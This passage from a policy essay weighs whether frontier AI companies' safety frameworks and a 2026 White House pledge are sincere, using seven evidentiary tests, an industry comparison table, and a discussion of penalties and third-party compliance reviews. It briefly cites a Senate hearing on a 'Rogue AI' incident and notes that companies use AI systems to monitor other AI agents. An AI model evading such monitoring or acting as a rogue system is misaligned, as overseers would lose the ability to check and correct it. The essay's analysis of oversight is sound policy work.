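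The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 58% after seeing both acts. Nobody has measured the real chances, so a precise percentage for an actual company would be misleading. But to use the method, critics have to estimate how likely a sincere company would have been to do the same thing, which they often fail to do.

### Seven tests

Each of these tests is based on conduct that a strategic company would be less likely to choose, but a company could also fail any of them for innocent reasons, which weakens them.

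1. Cost when the promise binds: did the company keep its promise once that meant losing money or time? A promise that won't take effect for years costs almost nothing to make. But a sincere company may also retreat, because it underestimated the expense or came to think that the promise would not reduce risk.

2. Outside verification: can someone the company doesn't control check its claims? An honest company gains from proof, while one with something to hide loses. A sincere company may still refuse because reviewers could leak its secrets. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

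3. Timing: do promises appear when a law looks likely and fade when the threat passes? OpenAI published a proposal for national rules on 2 June 2026, the day after an executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, as Khan noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A sincere company might well choose the same week, because legislators are listening. Governments can also choose the date. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the 2023 announcement, presented the companies' promises alongside plans for an executive order and legislation.

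4. Agreement between public statements and lobbying: do the company and its trade associations ask officials for what the company supports in public? A mismatch can be innocent, since a company may want regulation but think a particular bill is badly written, and a trade association has other members to satisfy. A match can also be cheap. OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Two weeks later the Senate talks had stalled. Supporting a bill costs little if it probably won't pass.

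5. Response to codification: does the company accept a law that requires what it has already promised? Refusing suggests that it wanted to remain free to stop. But a law adds penalties and paperwork even for a company that complies, and it may fix a poor test in place.

6. Direction of revisions: do changes make the promises stricter or looser, and when? Loosening a promise just before it takes effect is the most suspicious pattern. A company may also drop a test because it has learned that the test doesn't work, so it matters whether it adds something equally protective.

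7. Internal documents and staff testimony: what did the people who made the decision write and say at the time? Pay and budgets are useful evidence here. Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether a company rewards staff for complying with its framework and protects them from interference by the product team. Testimony can mislead because employees who leave unhappy have more reason to speak out than those who are content.

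The codification test is hard to apply when the company wants a different law. In 2024 OpenAI cited the White House commitments when it opposed a California bill. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the same commitments as a possible basis for a national law. A company could take both positions because it sincerely wants one set of national rules, or because it always prefers whichever law is furthest from being passed.

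### When a law would also hurt competitors

In the example, a strategic company has a 50% chance of endorsing a law like its own framework. Suppose that chance rises to 70% because the law would burden the company's competitors more than the company. A sincere company is equally likely to endorse the law, so an endorsement doesn't change the odds that the company is sincere. If the strategic company's chance rose to 90% instead, an endorsement would be mild evidence of a strategic motive.

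This possibility makes some legislators suspicious of any regulation that the leading companies request. Senator Josh Hawley criticised AI executives for backing measures that he said would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers also complained after the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about rules for frontier models.

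*Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Meta and Nvidia had argued against excessive regulation and did not support a slowdown. This disagreement is evidence against the claim that regulation simply protects large companies, since they should all want it if that were true. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation to protect themselves, because a slowdown would hurt a company that sells chips, or one that is trying to catch up, more than it would hurt the leaders.

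A better test is whether a company supports provisions that would be at least as expensive for itself as for its competitors. Hawley's own proposal would make developers liable for harm caused by agents they recklessly designed. Companies with the most capable and widely used agents would have the most to lose, so their support would be hard to explain as an attack on smaller competitors. Anthropic's 2024 proposal on shared liability came closer to meeting this test than its endorsement of SB 53.

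### The cases compared

The table applies the seven tests to the two older industries and the main AI cases. "Unknown" means the public evidence is missing or too recent to judge.

| Test | Responsible Care (chemicals) | INPO (nuclear) | 2023 commitments | Anthropic | OpenAI | 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost when the promise binds | Low, since the codes set no targets | High, including dearer insurance for poor performers | Little evidence that companies kept the expensive promises | Kept its filters, dropped its pledge to pause | Shelved a model, but after an attack | Unknown |
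| Outside verification | None at first | Staff from other utilities inspect plants; the NRC does too | Four of the first seven companies showed outside testing | Outside trust can request reviews | METR investigated the July attack | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| Timing | Began before Bhopal in Canada, after it in the US | After an accident, amid calls for strict rules | Congress and the White House were discussing rules | No federal law was close | After President Biden's executive order | Bills pending, Senate talks stalled |
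| Lobbying | Fought disclosure laws | INPO doesn't lobby; members' lobbying unknown | Trade groups cited the commitments against SB 1047 | Public positions mostly match; private lobbying unknown | Sought national rules, opposed SB 1047 | Signatories disagree about regulation |
| Codification | Unknown for its own codes | Unknown | Some trade groups resisted SB 53 | Endorsed SB 53, but kept its firmest promises voluntary | Asked California not to add its own requirements | Signatories said it may make sense "over time" |
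| Revisions | Stricter | Stricter | Unknown | Weaker on pausing, more reporting | Weaker on pausing; effect of the 2026 rewrite unknown | Firmer, with dates set in December |
| Documents and testimony | Evidence of spending against laws, but not of why companies joined | A historian stresses fear of another accident | Unknown | A leader's account of the 2026 rewrite | Former staff question its compliance | Unknown |

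The American programmes, the two frameworks and the pledges all appeared after an accident or while officials were discussing rules, so timing is little help in telling programmes that worked from those that didn't.

The direction of revisions differs more. The chemical and nuclear programmes became stricter after critics or serious failures exposed their weaknesses, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their pledges to pause. However, the older programmes had more time to improve. Nuclear operators were also under pressure from their insurer and the NRC, so their compliance is weak evidence of their motives.

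Anthropic does better than OpenAI at codifying its commitments, but OpenAI gave up more in 2026, when it shelved a model. OpenAI said it did so because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). If so, safety staff influenced an expensive decision, though OpenAI had an obvious reason to give that explanation.

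Other testimony from OpenAI is less favourable. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026) reports that three researchers who said the company had fired them wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the White House pledge "no substitute for hard law". These accounts give reason to doubt that self-regulation is enough, but they don't show why OpenAI published its framework or signed the pledge.

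The pledge became firmer after the November elections. On the day of the signing, a law had looked unlikely. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) noted that Speaker Mike Johnson had promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

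Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. It also describes a reworked FRONTIER Act with new audit and disclosure duties for AI that helps build other AI models.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the pledge, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. It would also "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January.

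One would expect this sequence if the companies wanted to head off a stronger threat of regulation. But two months is also a normal amount of time to settle details, and the administration had its own reasons to make self-regulation look credible to the new Congress. The auditors' findings, and how the companies respond to any faults, will be better evidence than the dates.

### Mixed and changing motives

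Most real companies probably want both safety and political benefits, whereas the numerical example sorts them into two kinds. On the day of the White House signing, Altman said on television that OpenAI sometimes chose not to train a model. He wanted the company to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Someone could say this because they want to calm the public or because they think people will have less to fear once the models are safe.

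It is more useful to ask what a company would do if safety and political advantage conflicted. A company might pay for safeguards that cost 1% of its revenue but not for those that cost 20%. Observers can therefore learn little about its commitment to expensive safeguards from evidence that it is sincere about cheap ones.

Motives also change. New investors can make a founder less willing to accept delays. A company that hires safety researchers for show may end up with an influential group of employees who take the work seriously. Researchers should therefore compare each promise with documents from the same period, and update their judgement when a company's leadership or finances change.

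### Why a regulator may not need to know

At a Senate hearing the day after the signing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said companies could choose to stop being "morally bound", as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026). Sincere companies could do this too, because their leaders can leave or change their minds, so a regulator who judges a company's motive correctly today could be wrong about it next year.

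Penalties work without anyone having to judge whether a company is sincere. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the savings. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and reviewers catch half of all violations. The penalty then has to be more than $100 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is far too small to make such a company install that safeguard, even if the state caught every violation. A sincere company would install it anyway, and would benefit if penalties stopped competitors from saving money by leaving it out.

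Outside checks can also help sincere companies stay careful. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers will cut more corners if they fear that rivals will exploit their caution to outcompete them, and that they can more easily be careful if they know others are too. This matters for frameworks with a clause on rivals, such as OpenAI's.

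One way to provide such checks is a third-party compliance review, in which an independent body examines whether a company is following its own framework. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission them. In the fuller versions that Homewood and colleagues describe, a review would work like this:

1. The reviewer turns the framework into a list of specific controls, such as who may approve a release.
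2. It checks each control against internal documents, interviews with staff, and technical evidence such as code and monitoring systems.
3. It reports the results to the company's board and managers, and the company publishes a summary.
4. The company delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.
5. The reviewer repeats the process every 12 months.

Some evidence suggests that reviews change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

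No existing type of firm has all the skills needed to review whether an AI company is complying with its safety framework. The four largest accounting firms have reviewed compliance in many industries but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand the models but have not carried out compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, though this could make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

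A company interested only in appearances could choose a much weaker version. In Homewood and colleagues' minimalist option, an accounting firm reviews sources such as public statements and organisation charts, with no fixed schedule. The company announces that a review took place, without delaying anything. The 2026 pledge could produce reviews of this kind. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the pledge's text doesn't identify the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test.

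Stronger reviews also have weaknesses. Londono welcomes letting companies choose their own auditor because it avoids government licensing, but companies can then avoid strict auditors. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor, or at least by excluding firms that sell the company other services.

Staff may also stay silent because they fear retaliation or want to protect their pay, which can depend on releasing a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection and bonuses for compliance. Lawyers may discourage thorough reviews, because a company that learns of a danger and does nothing can more easily lose a negligence case. A legal duty to hold reviews would mean companies could no longer choose to skip them.

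Reviewers can't check everything themselves, either. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that in many cases AI agents do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A reviewer would have to test whether that monitoring works instead of reading every record.

Compliance reviews share SB 53's main limitation, since they hold a company only to its own framework. Legislators therefore also need to set minimum requirements or require a separate adequacy review of whether following the framework would keep risk acceptable.

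Even then, a company's motive would matter for dangers that no rule anticipated. Its staff would probably see them first, and the company would have to decide whether to investigate and whether to tell anyone.
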